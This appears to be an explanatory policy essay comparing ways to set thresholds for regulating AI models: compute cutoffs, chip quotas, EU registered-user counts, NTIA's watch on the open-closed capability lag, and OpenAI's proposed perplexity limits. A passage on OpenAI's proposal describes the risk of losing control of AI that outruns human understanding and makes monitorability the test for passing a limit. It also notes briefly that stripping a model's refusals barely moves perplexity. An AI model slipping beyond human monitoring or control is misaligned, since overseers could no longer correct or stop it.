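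If harm rises gradually with compute, there is no natural threshold, and the choice depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. In a hypothetical example, 5 of the next 100 models are dangerous. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP covers 40 models, including all 5, while 10<sup>26</sup> covers 10, including 4. The lower threshold therefore requires 30 more evaluations to catch one more dangerous model. At $2 million per evaluation, this is worth doing if that model would otherwise cause more than $60 million of harm on average.

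Justifying a quota on chips requires different evidence about how much misuse changes when a country's stock changes. If the elasticity of misuse with respect to the stock were 0.1, as in the lower estimates for guns, halving the stock would reduce misuse by about 7% (1 − 0.5<sup>0.1</sup>). If it were 0.7, the reduction would be about 38%. A government might accept the economic cost of a quota only for the larger reduction.

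None of the rules cites evidence of either sort. The closest is the bureau's statement that experts expected danger from models above 10<sup>26</sup>, but this is a forecast without test results, and the bureau called compute only a "reasonable proxy" for performance. Its analysis of cluster sizes covered what it takes to train a leading model and did not estimate how much harm a smaller quota would prevent. These numbers may still be a sensible rough way to decide who gets inspected, but they are much harder to defend as a level of supply above which misuse becomes unacceptable.

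### Counting users

The EU act has an alternative based on how many people a model reaches. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, it can consider benchmark results, the number of registered users and several other criteria. The act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

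Counting users works best for closed services. When people used Grok to make sexualised images of strangers, the harm reached the scale it did because Grok was available on a popular website. Regulators could learn little from the amount of compute used to train it, but a count of its users would have identified it as a service worth checking.

A threshold on registered business users works badly for open models because people who run a private copy don't register with anyone. A model could have 10,000 registered business users through hosting companies and a million private copies, or the reverse. Download counts don't show how many people have a model either. The number of users also rises only after release, when nobody can withdraw the weights.

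### Watching the gap

In 2024, NTIA proposed monitoring open models without setting a threshold in advance. After receiving 332 public comments, it concluded that the evidence did not justify either restricting open weights or promising never to restrict them. It recommended that the government collect evidence on specific risks, evaluate it against indicators agreed in advance, and then act, if necessary by restricting access to models.

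Among other things, it wanted the government to measure the lag between closed and open models. This lag is a much better guide to what unlicensed actors can do than a count of chips. If a closed model showed a dangerous ability in March and the lag for that ability was five months, officials would have until about August to prepare or consider a restriction. AISI's July 2026 measurements of hacking are the sort of evidence such a plan needs.

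The plan's weakness is that it relies on a quick decision and sets no level at which the government would have to act. NTIA itself warned that evidence of a risk might appear only after a developer had built or released the model. Mistral, a French company, published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A government that waited for the first reports of misuse could have restricted only later models.

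### A limit on perplexity

The newest proposal measures what training has achieved, whatever amount of compute it took. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits based partly on perplexity, as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and the model gave each one that actually came next a probability of p<sub>i</sub>, then

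perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limit would automatically account for better algorithms, since they also lower perplexity, and this answers part of Hooker's objection.

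OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* justifies its proposal by the risk of losing control of AI. It argues that even a well-behaved AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. It also calls for shared standards to limit misuse by third parties, but its test for going past the first limit is whether people can monitor the model. The company calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and would combine it with other evaluations. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki didn't name a first limit or a date, so there is no number to justify yet.

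According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki accepts that perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because models divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a page into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 4, a second model that splits it into 1,250 tokens and predicts the whole page equally well has a perplexity of about 3 (4<sup>0.8</sup>). Measuring per character would fix this, but the laboratories would also need a common text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's published figures are for its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

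A limit on perplexity could also lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. They could then make a model more capable without crossing the limit, much as they can stay below a compute threshold by using more inference.

A perplexity score leaves out factors that are especially important for misuse. A framework such as Artex can make the same model far better at breaking into networks without changing its perplexity. Removing a model's refusals may hardly change its perplexity either. However, anyone can measure an open model's perplexity on any text, so open developers would find it harder than closed ones to report a false figure.

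Those developers would first have to agree to the limit. Altman presented the idea as a way to further the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pact from September that is not legally enforceable. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it, but Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek did not. If the American laboratories stopped at a limit for six months while the Chinese ones kept going, a four-month gap could close, and defenders would lose the head start they get from having better models than attackers. The open developers might slow down too, since they learn partly from closed models, but nobody knows by how much.
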